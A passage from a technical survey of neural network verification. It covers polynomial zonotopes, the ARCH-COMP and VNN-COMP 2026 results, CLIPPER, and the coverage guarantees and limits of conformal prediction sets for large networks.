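The exponents $E_{ki}$ are non-negative integers. Several terms can share a factor $\alpha_k$, while each $\beta_j$ appears in only one term. The shape need not be convex. For example, the points $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$ form an arc of a parabola. An ordinary zonotope has to represent $\alpha^2$ as a separate quantity between 0 and 1, so it covers the whole rectangle $[-1,1] \times [0,1]$.

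Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, replace each activation function with a quadratic curve and an error interval. For a ReLU with bounds $-2$ and $2$, a formula by Trapiello and colleagues gives

$$h = 0.25z^2 + 0.5z + 0.125 + 0.125e,$$

where the error term is a quarter of the size of the one in the linear version. Adding both hidden neurons of the running example gives

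$$y = 0.5(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + x_1 + 0.25 + 0.125e_1 + 0.125e_2.$$

| Enclosure | Range of $y$ | Range of $x_1' = x_1 - 0.5y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable set | $[0, 2]$ | $[-1, 0]$ |
| Exact range of $y$, link lost | $[0, 2]$ | $[-2, 1]$ |
| Zonotope, link kept | $[-1, 3]$ | $[-1.5, 0.5]$ |
| Polynomial zonotope, link kept | $[-0.5, 2.5]$ | $[-1.25, 0.25]$ |

A Taylor model also writes each quantity as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval remainder that covers all the errors so far. Since the state and the action are polynomials in the same variables, the model preserves the dependence between them. But the remainder is a box, so it is subject to wrapping. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute part of their method's advantage to the fact that a polynomial zonotope stores its errors as generators, which avoids the rapid growth of the remainder.

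In a 2022 comparison, verifying a unicycle model with a 500-neuron controller took 3 seconds with polynomial zonotopes, 93 with the tool JuliaReach and 526 with Sherlock. Verifying a cruise controller took 2 seconds with polynomial zonotopes, and 312 and 1,512 with two tools that use Taylor models. The comparison is rough because the other tools' times came from earlier papers. Polynomial zonotopes failed on one benchmark that another tool verified in 3 seconds.

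### The cost of checking a polynomial zonotope

The largest value of an ordinary zonotope in a given direction has a simple formula. For a polynomial zonotope, finding it means maximizing a polynomial in many variables, which is too slow to do exactly for every neuron. Verifiers therefore usually enclose the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary one, which treats every product of factors as independent. In the running example, this widens the range of $y$ from $[-0.5, 2.5]$ to $[-1, 2.5]$.

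The loss can be much larger. Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes*, give an example whose first coordinate is

$$2 + \alpha_1\alpha_2^4 - \alpha_1\alpha_2^2.$$

The last two terms nearly cancel, so the true range is $[1.75, 2.25]$. The ordinary zonotope gives $[0, 4]$, which is eight times as wide. They replace $\alpha_2^4$ with $\alpha_2^2$ and add an error term of at most 0.25, the largest difference between the two powers on $[-1,1]$. The remaining terms then cancel exactly, and the bound is again $[1.75, 2.25]$.

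Splitting the set would also tighten the bound, but Ladner and Althoff point out that this requires especially heavy computation in a feedback loop, because the verifier must evaluate the network on every piece at every step.

### The 2026 contest for neural network control

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools for control systems, has a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes this year's results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, some with several variants. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes throughout. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

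CORA and CROWN-Reach each verified 14 instances and falsified 7, while JuliaReach verified 11 and falsified 4. These totals do not show the large differences on individual problems. In the table, "pieces" are the subsets that a tool divided the initial set into.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | unknown |
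| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | verified, 67 s, 225 pieces | verified, 825 s, 72 pieces |
| Robot navigation, ordinary controller | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s, 640 pieces | not verified |
| Robot navigation, controller trained on sets | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s, 25 pieces | verified, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |

CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, but reached no verdict on the double pendulum. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only for an initial set with ranges 100 times narrower. The two navigation controllers perform the same task, so the difference between their rows comes from training. Using sets during training made the network much easier to verify, as with certified training for image classifiers.

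Two benchmarks remain unsolved in their original form. One is the docking problem, where the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, which gives the safe set a curved boundary. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to that boundary. CORA's enclosure also grows out of control over the 40-second run, although simulated trajectories look stable. JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of initial velocities.

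The other unsolved benchmark is CartPole, where a cart balances a pole by moving sideways. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so the verifier has to pass through the loop 500 times. CORA proved the property after shrinking each range of the initial set to 40% of its width, but no tool proved it for the full set.

The way a tool models time can change whether the property is true. immrax assumes that the network updates its action continuously instead of holding it for a control period. The other three tools verified the single-pendulum benchmark with a held action, but immrax found a violation under continuous control. (The results for immrax on a spacecraft attitude benchmark are inconsistent: the table marks it as falsified, but the text describes it as verified.)

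The outcomes are almost the same as in 2025. JuliaReach became several times faster on some problems after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model software. The controllers are still small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

### Concrete and symbolic reachability

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) adapted branch and bound to feedback loops. Its method, CLIPPER, copies the controller and plant once for each time step and joins the copies into one long network. Linear bounds can then pass through the whole sequence, much as CROWN's bounds pass through layers. For the plant's nonlinear functions, CLIPPER computes bounds on a grid of points and fits one linear function below them and one above.

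CLIPPER can compute the reachable sets in two ways. Concrete reachability, the default, encloses the states in a box after every step and starts the next step from that box. Symbolic reachability computes linear bounds on a later state in terms of the initial state and all the disturbances since. In the rotation example, concrete reachability gives a box 16 times too wide after eight steps. Symbolic reachability multiplies the eight rotations together, which gives $x_8 = x_0$, so it returns the original square.

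Symbolic reachability still depends on the boxes from the concrete pass, because each linear bound on a curved function holds only over the range those boxes give. If the boxes are very wide, the linear bounds are loose too. CLIPPER therefore runs the concrete pass first and uses the symbolic method only at the steps where the check fails.

When that is not enough, CLIPPER splits a neuron or a state variable, and it can split the state at any time step. With 96 pieces in both cases, splitting at intermediate steps reduced the volume of the final sets by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 compared with splitting only the initial set, but took 15% to 25% longer.

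Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 contest, after replacing continuous motion with discrete time steps. CLIPPER produced a result on 10 instances, CORA on 8, immrax on 7, and CROWN-Reach, which they had to modify for discrete time, on 4. CLIPPER was the fastest on most of the instances it solved. No tool solved the quadrotor or the docking problem.

CORA produced the smallest final set on six instances and CLIPPER on two. On the unicycle, CORA took 13 seconds and CLIPPER took 79, and CORA was also faster on both navigation problems. In all three problems, the reachable set turns as the vehicle changes direction. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping is the likely cause, since CLIPPER reports every reachable set as a box.

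These results apply to the discretised systems, which can behave differently from the originals. In simulations, four of the 12 properties appear to fail in discrete time. Tools in the 2026 contest verified three of those four in continuous time, one for a pendulum and two for a cart on a spring.

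## Conformal sets, whose coverage is estimated from samples

On the docking and CartPole benchmarks, no verifier could prove the safety property for the full initial set. An analyst can still run such a system many times and use conformal prediction to build a conformal set from the results. This method requires no access to the network's weights, so it works on networks far too large for the verifiers in the earlier sections.

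### Scores and ranks

The most common version, split conformal prediction, starts with a score, a number that measures how unusual a result is. The analyst fixes the score in advance, often with the help of separate training data, then computes it for $m$ calibration samples and sorts the values so that $R_1 \le \dots \le R_m$. If $\epsilon$ is the acceptable miss rate, the threshold is the score with rank

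$$\ell = \lceil (m+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil.$$

The conformal set contains every result whose score is at most $R_\ell$.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means the calibration scores and the new score are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent samples from one distribution satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the combined ranking. It is at most $R_\ell$ when it takes one of the first $\ell$ places, which has probability $\ell/(m+1) \ge 1-\epsilon$. No assumptions about the network or the shape of the distribution are needed.

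For a miss rate of 5%, the analyst needs at least 19 samples. With 19, the rank is also 19, so the threshold is the largest score. With fewer, the formula gives a rank larger than the number of samples.

### Average coverage and the coverage of one set

The 95% in this argument is marginal coverage, an average over both the new sample and the calibration samples. In practice, the analyst uses one calibration set, and the resulting conformal set may cover more or less than 95%. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, calculate that 43.6% of 100-sample calibration sets give less than 95% coverage.

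A two-level guarantee deals with this by stating a confidence as well as a coverage. Suppose the threshold is the largest of $m$ scores. Coverage falls below 95% only if all $m$ scores are below the 95% quantile, the value that 95% of all scores do not exceed. The probability of this is $0.95^m$, which is 4.85% for $m = 59$. The largest of 59 scores therefore gives at least 95% coverage with just over 95% confidence. With 58 scores, the confidence is just under 95%.

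The average rule would use rank 57, the third largest of the 59 scores, and 43% of calibration sets would then fall short. For a general rank $\ell$ and continuous scores, the confidence that coverage is at least $1-\epsilon$ is

$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{m-\ell} \binom{m}{i}\,\epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{m-i}.$$

Huang and colleagues tested both rules with 100 samples. At that sample size, the two-level rule uses the second largest score and the average rule uses the fifth largest. Coverage fell below 95% in 3.7% of 1,000 calibration sets with the two-level rule and in 44.2% with the average rule. The two-level rule's stronger guarantee made the final set 27% larger by volume with 100 samples, but only 3% larger with 5,000.

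The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of inputs or outputs. For example, 59 samples are enough for both a network with two inputs and one whose input is an image of two million pixels.

### Missing part of the reachable set

With $y$ itself as the score and inputs uniform on the square, the 95% set for the running example is about $[0, 1.81]$, while the reachable set is $[0, 2]$. As the first section noted, the property $y \le 1.9$ holds throughout the 95% set although it is false. Adding up the areas in the four triangles shows how often it fails:

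$$P(y > t) = \frac{(2-t)(6-t)}{16} \quad \text{for } 0 \le t \le 2.$$

This equals 5% at $t \approx 1.81$ and about 2.6% at $t = 1.9$, so about 2.6% of inputs break the property.

The conformal guarantee still holds, because 2.6% is within the 5% it allows. With only 59 samples and the largest score as the threshold, the result depends on which samples are drawn. The property passes on the about 22% of calibration sets that contain no violation.

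A conformal set can therefore be smaller than the reachable set, so it is not an enclosure. If it is smaller than a verifier's enclosure for the same network, the difference may include outputs that the network can produce.

### How the score determines the shape

The same samples can produce sets of different shapes, depending on the score. In the running example, the hidden pair $(h_1, h_2)$ fills a triangle of area 2 with corners $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The table shows the 95% sets for two scores.

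| Score | Shape of the set | Area | Largest $h_1 + h_2$ in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(h_1, h_2)$ | square, each side from 0 to 1.55 | 2.41 | 3.11 |
| $h_1 + h_2$ | triangle, $h_1 + h_2 \le 1.81$ | 1.64 | 1.81 |

The square is larger than the reachable triangle but still misses its corners at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. It also contains pairs that no input produces, so it cannot be used to prove the true property $y \le 2.5$. A badly shaped conformal set can be too small in some directions and too large in others.

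For networks with many outputs, the simplest score gives a box, or hyper-rectangle. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe it for segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. For output $y$, the score is

$$R = \max_k \frac{|y_k - c_k|}{\tau_k},$$

where $c_k$ is the average of coordinate $k$ over a training sample and $\tau_k$ is its largest deviation there. The conformal set is then the box $|y_k - c_k| \le \tau_k R_\ell$. A single score covers all coordinates at once. Calibrating each coordinate separately would mean dividing the miss rate among them. One of their networks has 8.3 million outputs, so a total miss rate of 0.1% would take more than eight billion samples.

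A box ignores dependence between outputs and tends to be large when the network has millions of them. The analyst can instead write the network as $f = g + (f - g)$, where the surrogate $g$ is a simpler function whose outputs the analyst can enclose. The analyst then calibrates a box for the error $f - g$ and adds it to the enclosure of $g$. If the surrogate is accurate, the errors are much smaller than the outputs, so the box enlarges the enclosure only slightly.

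Earlier work trained a small ReLU network as the surrogate and then had to verify it. Hashemi and colleagues replace it with a clipping block. They sample several thousand outputs of the original network and take their convex hull. For each new output, a linear program finds the nearest point of the hull, and $g$ returns that point. The outputs of $g$ therefore lie in the hull, and the calibrated box only has to cover the distance from the hull to the real outputs. To keep the linear program manageable, they first project the outputs onto a few main directions, which adds error that the box must also cover.

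The hull can capture dependence between outputs, such as two class scores that rise and fall together, but the method does not use this when it checks whether a pixel is robust. As with interval bounds, it compares only the lowest and highest value of each class score over the set, and it labels a pixel robust if the original class's lowest score exceeds every other class's highest.

In *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) start with a zonotope enclosure of an unknown linear system. The enclosure is sound, given a bound on the noise, but very loose. They train a transformer to predict tighter sets and calibrate its errors, so the resulting sets cover most trajectories rather than all of them.

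### Results on segmentation networks

Hashemi and colleagues applied these methods to four large networks. The threshold was the second largest calibration score in each case.

| Images | Network parameters | Method | Calibration samples | Coverage and confidence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays, 512 × 512 | 14.8 million | clipping block | 8,000 | 99.9%, 99.7% | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans, 304 × 304 | 5.5 million | clipping block | 8,000 | 99.9%, 99.7% | 9.8 min |
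| Street scenes (CamVid), 720 × 960 | 12.5 million | clipping block | 8,000 | 99.9%, 99.7% | 18.3 min |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes), 1024 × 2048 | 65.9 million | box | 921 | 99%, 99.7% | 3.5 min |

The verifiers α,β-CROWN and NNV ran out of memory on the first three networks. The conformal method's running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to process the samples, and hardly at all on the perturbation's size.

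To measure conservatism, they drew a million further perturbations of one CamVid image, with about 41,000 pixels darkened. Only about 3 in a million outputs fell outside the set, although the guarantee allowed 1,000 in a million. The sampled outputs' ranges were on average 53% as wide as the set's, though an unsampled perturbation could still produce an output outside the set.

### Zono-conformal prediction

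The methods above choose a shape first and then calibrate its size. Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues (2025), in *Zono-Conformal Prediction*, do both with one linear program and one data set. They insert unknown offsets $u$ into the network, one at each output and others at randomly chosen hidden neurons. A linear approximation of their effect gives the set

$$\mathcal{Y}(x) = \{\, f(x) + D(x)\,u \;:\; |u_i| \le \alpha_i \,\},$$

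where column $i$ of $D(x)$ shows how offset $i$ moves the output. This is a zonotope, and its shape changes with the input $x$. The linear program looks for the limits $\alpha_i$ that make the sets as small as possible while each still contains its recorded answer.

The recorded answers are measurements, such as the actual output of a solar installation. Coverage here is therefore about the network's prediction errors, whereas the segmentation sets describe how its output varies.

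Because the program fits many numbers to the same data, it can overfit. Scenario theory, which bounds how often new samples violate constraints fitted to old ones, accounts for this. With $k$ fitted limits and no discarded samples, the confidence that coverage is at least $1-\epsilon$ is at least

$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{m}{i}\,\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{m-i}.$$

For $k = 1$ this is the rule for the largest score, which needs 59 samples for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. With 15 limits, the number used in several of the experiments, the requirement rises to about 430 samples.

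Lützow and colleagues tested the method on ten regression and four classification tasks, with 30 networks for each. Overall, the zonotopes were smaller than the sets from standard conformal prediction, which calibrates an interval for each output. The reduction in size was largest where the outputs were correlated, as in predicting solar power for each of the next four hours. On two other tasks, the zonotopes were almost boxes and the reduction was small.

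The next table gives the miss rate guaranteed with 90% confidence for some of the regression tasks. Discarding outliers makes the sets smaller but raises this rate, which weakens the guarantee.

| Task | Intervals, none discarded | Zonotopes, none discarded | Intervals, 5 discarded per output | Zonotopes, 5 discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (77 samples, 2 outputs) | 5.0% | 25.1% | 26.2% | 49.3% |
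| Solar power (about 860 samples, 4 outputs) | 0.8% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| RF1 (about 900 samples, 8 outputs) | 1.3% | 3.0% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Five tasks with 1,000 samples, 2 outputs | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 4.5% |

Zonotopes have a weaker guarantee than intervals in most cases, although coverage on test data was similar. The exception is RF1 with discarding, where the interval method can drop up to five samples for each of eight outputs. A version of Lützow and colleagues' method that encloses each zonotope in a box has the same guaranteed rates as the zonotope version. The weaker guarantee therefore comes from the number of fitted limits, not the zonotope shape.

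### Adversaries do not sample

An attacker looks for the worst input, so the new result is not exchangeable with the calibration samples. In the running example, an attacker who chooses $(1, 0)$ always gets a result outside the 95% set.

The difference grows with the number of inputs. On Cityscapes, Hashemi and colleagues compared their box with two randomised smoothing methods, SegCertify and AdaptiveCertify. The table shows the share of pixels each method could not certify.

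| ℓ2 radius | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Conformal box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

The smoothing methods cover every perturbation within the radius, but only for a smoothed version of the network. The conformal result applies to the original network but covers only 99% of perturbations drawn uniformly from the ball. Each image has 6.3 million values, and a random point in a ball of that dimension typically moves only about 1/2,500 of the radius along any one direction, whereas an attacker can use the whole radius in the most harmful direction. The conformal figures barely change when the radius grows almost fivefold, which suggests that random perturbations of this size have little effect on the network.

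Random sampling is a reasonable model for some disturbances, such as sensor noise. Hashemi and colleagues also suggest using robust conformal inference to cover worst-case distributions, but leave this to future work. That method tolerates only a limited change in the distribution, as the next formula shows.

### Distributions shift

The conditions in use may differ from those during calibration even without an attacker. One remedy is to choose a higher rank. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, use

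$$\ell^* = \lceil (m+1)(1 + 1/m)(1 - \epsilon + \tau) \rceil,$$

where $\tau$ bounds the total variation between the old and new score distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. With 1,000 samples, a 5% miss rate and $\tau = 0.03$, the rank rises from 951 to 982. In the running example, this moves the threshold from about 1.81 to about 1.92, and $y \le 1.9$ no longer passes.

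If $\tau$ is 5% or more, the formula requires a rank above 1,000 and gives no set. An attacker who always uses the same input changes the score distribution by a total variation of 1, far beyond this limit. Even for small shifts, somebody has to know $\tau$, but the calibration data contain no information about future conditions.

Huang and colleagues instead choose a score that a shift affects less. They fit a linear model to recorded trajectories and use zonotopes to enclose the model's predictions for every allowed starting state and control input. The score for a trajectory is the model's largest prediction error over all time steps. The zonotopes already account for the starting state and control input, so the calibration only has to account for noise and the model's inaccuracy.

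They compared this with two methods that calibrate state positions directly, using a five-dimensional linear system and a 95% coverage target. The table shows the actual coverage.

| Test conditions | Prediction error | Distance from the model's sets | Box around recorded states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Start at corners of the initial set | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
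| Different controller | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner start and constant extreme input | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The more robust sets had about six times the volume of the others. The method assumes that the noise stays the same, and a strict guarantee under a new controller also needs a bound on the model's error. Huang and colleagues do not yet have a way to obtain that bound from data.

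### A small miss can be far away

A coverage guarantee limits how often a result falls outside the set, but not how far outside. Suppose one adds a third neuron to the running example:

$$y' = y + 10{,}000 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.99).$$

The new neuron is active for only about 1 in 80,000 inputs, so the 95% set barely changes. But at the corner $(1,1)$, the output is 102 instead of 2. Even a calibration set of 8,000 samples has only about a 10% chance of including an input where the neuron is active.

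In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (July 2026), Liu, Tabbara and colleagues ask how many samples it takes to recover the reachable set's geometry as well. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and reachable sets, which is the greatest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. If this error is $r$, every reachable point lies within $r$ of the estimate, and the estimate extends no more than $r$ beyond the reachable set.

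They consider a system with $n$ state variables that runs for time $T$. A constant $L$ limits how quickly nearby trajectories separate, so small distances grow by at most a factor of $e^{LT}$. The initial set has the volume of a ball of radius $R$ and contains no thin spikes, and the sampling must reach every part of it with some minimum density. Under these conditions, any method that sees only $N$ independently sampled end states has a probability above $\delta$ of missing the accuracy $r$ on some system if

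$$N < \frac{1}{2^{n+1}}\left(\frac{e^{LT}R}{r}\right)^{n} \ln\frac{1}{2\delta}.$$

They also prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed, which grows in nearly the same way. If the estimate contains all the sampled points, that many samples are enough to bring it within $r$ of every reachable state. A full Hausdorff guarantee also needs a limit on how far the estimate extends beyond the reachable set.

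The table evaluates the lower bound for an accuracy of one-tenth of $R$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

| State variables | Samples needed, $LT = 1$ | Samples needed, $LT = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 213 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 7.3 million | 2.9 billion |
| 12 | $4.6 \times 10^{13}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{18}$ |

For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, 59 samples are enough in every row.

The proof compares two initial sets, each a ball with a small hole in a different place. The flow stretches the holes until mistaking one set for the other causes an error larger than $r$. Samples from one set can distinguish it from the other only if at least one lands where the other set has its hole, and the holes' share of the volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

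An estimate that filled both holes would fail this accuracy test but would still be a safe enclosure. The lower bound therefore applies to recovering the exact shape and does not rule out every safe outer set. It also does not apply to a verifier that can read the network's weights, or to methods that choose each sample based on earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues tried such an adaptive method on simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints. We can calculate from their fitted trends how many times more samples it takes to halve the error.

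| State variables | Uniform sampling | Adversarial sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 6 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times |

Searching for extreme end states reduces the cost considerably, but the cost still rises quickly with dimension.

### Guaranteed bounds on a probability

If the input distribution is known, a verifier can bound the probability that a property holds without sampling error. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls. They use CROWN's linear bounds to identify safe boxes, where every input satisfies the property, and unsafe boxes, where every input violates it. The probability of satisfying the property is then at least the total probability of the safe boxes, and at most 1 minus that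 of the unsafe boxes.

For example, cutting the input region of the running example at $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_1 = 0.95$ bounds the probability that $y \le 1.9$. The inequality $y \le x_1 + 1$ from the polytope section proves that the strip $x_1 \le 0.9$ is safe, and this strip contains 95% of the probability. Since $y$ is never less than $2x_1$, every input with $x_1 > 0.95$ is unsafe, and these inputs contain 2.5% of the probability. The property therefore holds with probability between 95% and 97.5%. The true value is 97.4%, and cutting up the remaining strip would narrow the range further.

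Li and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs, for which the probability of a box has a simple formula. At each step, they split the undecided box with the highest probability. To choose the cut, they run the network on sample points and fit a regression tree, which places cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. A poor sample can slow the method down but cannot make the bounds wrong. The method was up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound on benchmarks that included the aircraft networks and a rocket-landing controller. These networks have few inputs, and the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the input dimension.

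The bounds are only as reliable as the input distribution, which engineers often know only in part. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) therefore describes each input by a list of intervals, with lower and upper limits on the probability of each. It describes the dependence between inputs by an imprecise copula. A copula specifies how separate distributions combine into a joint one, and the imprecise version gives only lower and upper limits for it. The resulting bounds hold for every distribution that fits this description.

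The dependence can matter even in the running example. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each uniform on $[-1, 1]$, but their relationship is unknown. The property $y \le 1.9$ always fails when $x_1 > 0.95$ and can fail only when $x_1 > 0.9$, so the probability of failure can be as low as 2.5% or as high as 5%. Assuming independence gives 2.6%, close to the lowest possible value.

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues pass these descriptions through each layer, widening the limits where needed to keep them valid. To add several inputs, they combine every interval of one with every interval of the others, so five inputs with ten intervals each give 100,000 combinations.

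## Comparing precision and cost across set shapes

Earlier sections measured precision in several ways, such as the width of a bound, the area of a set or the share of images proved. These measures can rank two enclosures differently, and none of them includes the computation each enclosure requires. The annual VNN-COMP contest gives every tool the same time limit for each problem, but it compares whole programs, and the shape of the sets is only one part of a program.

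### Measures of conservatism

The volume ratio is the enclosure's volume divided by the reachable set's volume. The Hausdorff distance, introduced in the previous section, is the distance from the reachable set to the enclosure's farthest point. In the running example, the box around the triangle of pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ has a volume ratio of 2 and the zonotope has 3.5, so the box is tighter by volume. But the box's corner $(2,2)$ is 1.41 away from the triangle, while no point of the zonotope is more than 1 away, so the zonotope is tighter by Hausdorff distance.

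Volume ratios are hard to interpret in high dimensions. If an enclosure is 1% too wide in each of 3,072 dimensions, its volume is about $2 \times 10^{13}$ times too large. The ratio is infinite if the reachable set has zero volume, like the curve of images from a moving camera.

The Hausdorff distance avoids both problems, but it depends on the units of the outputs and ignores the direction of the error. The intervals $[-1,2]$ and $[0,3]$ are both at distance 1 from the true range $[0,2]$, but only $[-1,2]$ proves $y \le 2.5$. Both measures also require the reachable set, which nobody knows exactly for a large network.

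Researchers therefore often compare a verifier's bound with the worst output an attack can find. A loose bound or a weak attack can widen the gap between the two. SoundnessBench, one of the contest's benchmarks, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, while SuperSimple, a tool that uses a standard gradient attack, found none.

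Verified accuracy can be measured without the reachable set or an attack, but it depends on the verifier's time limit. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks with certified training, each tested on 10,000 images. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image and left 2,994 of the 60,000 properties unresolved. If each of those ran to the limit, they took about 35 days of computing time in total.

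| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Verified accuracy | Unresolved | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
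| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The last column adds the unresolved share to the verified share. At radius 2/255, the standard network's verified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wide network could still be more robust, because the figures show only that it is harder to verify.

The share of "unknown" verdicts depends on which problems the benchmark includes. On the contest's CIFAR-100 benchmark, α,β-CROWN left 20% of the instances unsettled. The benchmark's designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, so the share would be lower on an ordinary test set.

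### The shapes on one network

The next table lists the bounds on $y$ from earlier sections. The true range is $[0,2]$. "Encloses" means the step adds conservatism in general.

| Set or relaxation | Affine layer | ReLU layer | Finding the largest value | Bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | encloses | exact | formula | $[0, 4]$ |
| Zonotope | exact | encloses | formula | $[-1, 3]$ |
| CROWN's lines, best slopes | exact | encloses | backward substitution | $[0, 3]$ |
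| Triangle relaxation | exact | encloses | linear program | $[0, 3]$ |
| Multi-neuron relaxation | exact | encloses | linear program | $[0, 2]$ |
| Star sets, split at unstable neurons | exact | exact | linear program per star | $[0, 2]$ |
| Polynomial zonotope | exact | encloses | usually via an ordinary zonotope | $[-1, 2.5]$ |
| Semidefinite relaxation | exact | encloses | semidefinite program | at most 2.41 |
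| Ellipsoid (disc as input set) | exact | encloses | formula | at most 2 |
| 95% conformal set | samples only | samples only | depends on the score | $[0, 1.81]$ |

The conformal set is the only one narrower than the true range, because it leaves out 5% of the outputs on purpose.

The sets in the first four rows are too loose to prove $y \le 2.5$ on the first attempt, but a few splits or a second pass is enough for each. A verifier with loose sets and a fast way to refine them can therefore settle the same problems as one with tight sets. Which verifier finishes first on a large network has to be tested experimentally, and the contest is the broadest such test.

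### The 2026 contest

VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in its regular track, and 6 benchmarks with 245 instances in an extended track. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each team set its tool's parameters and chose between a machine with a graphics processor (GPU) and one with 64 processor cores. The time limits for each benchmark were meant to total at most six hours.

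The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark and rescale them so that the best tool gets 100. With 24 benchmarks, the highest possible total was 2,400. Every benchmark has the same weight, so one of the 12 instances in cersyve counts as much as 90 of the 1,080 in safeNLP.

The table lists ten of the 13 tools. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. That competition had 16 regular benchmarks, so the maximum score was 1,600.

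| Tool | Main sets or bounds | Proved | Counterexamples | 2026 score | Share of maximum, 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds | 1,982 | 1,182 | 2344.0 | 98% → 98% |
| Vibecheck | several | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2278.6 | new → 95% |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1813.6 | 77% → 76% |
| NeuralSAT | logical search with an abstraction of the network | 1,639 | 998 | 1725.5 | 89% → 72% |
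| NNV | star sets, with a conformal option | 1,028 | 963 | 1149.5 | 50% → 48% |
| CORA | zonotopes | 878 | 898 | 1055.5 | 62% → 44% |
| n2v | star sets, zonotopes, boxes, with a conformal option | 632 | 1,045 | 984.5 | new → 41% |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds, no branching | 544 | 1,007 | 665.3 | new → 28% |
| nnenum | star sets | 683 | 695 | 489.3 | 46% → 20% |
| SobolBox | samples | 204 | 355 | 450.8 | 37% → 19% |

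Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and integer programming with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU.

A tool's share can be lower in 2026 without the tool having got worse, because the benchmarks changed and the scale depends on the best competitor. Penalties for wrong answers also affect the rankings. NeuralSAT proved more properties than PyRAT but finished behind it, mainly because it lost all its points on safeNLP to penalties.

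### Whether the best shape wins

Linear bounds finished first in both years, which might suggest that they are the best shape. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, but this does not explain the tool's win, because it scored the full 100 on each of the other 17 and lost points only on its own team's benchmarks.

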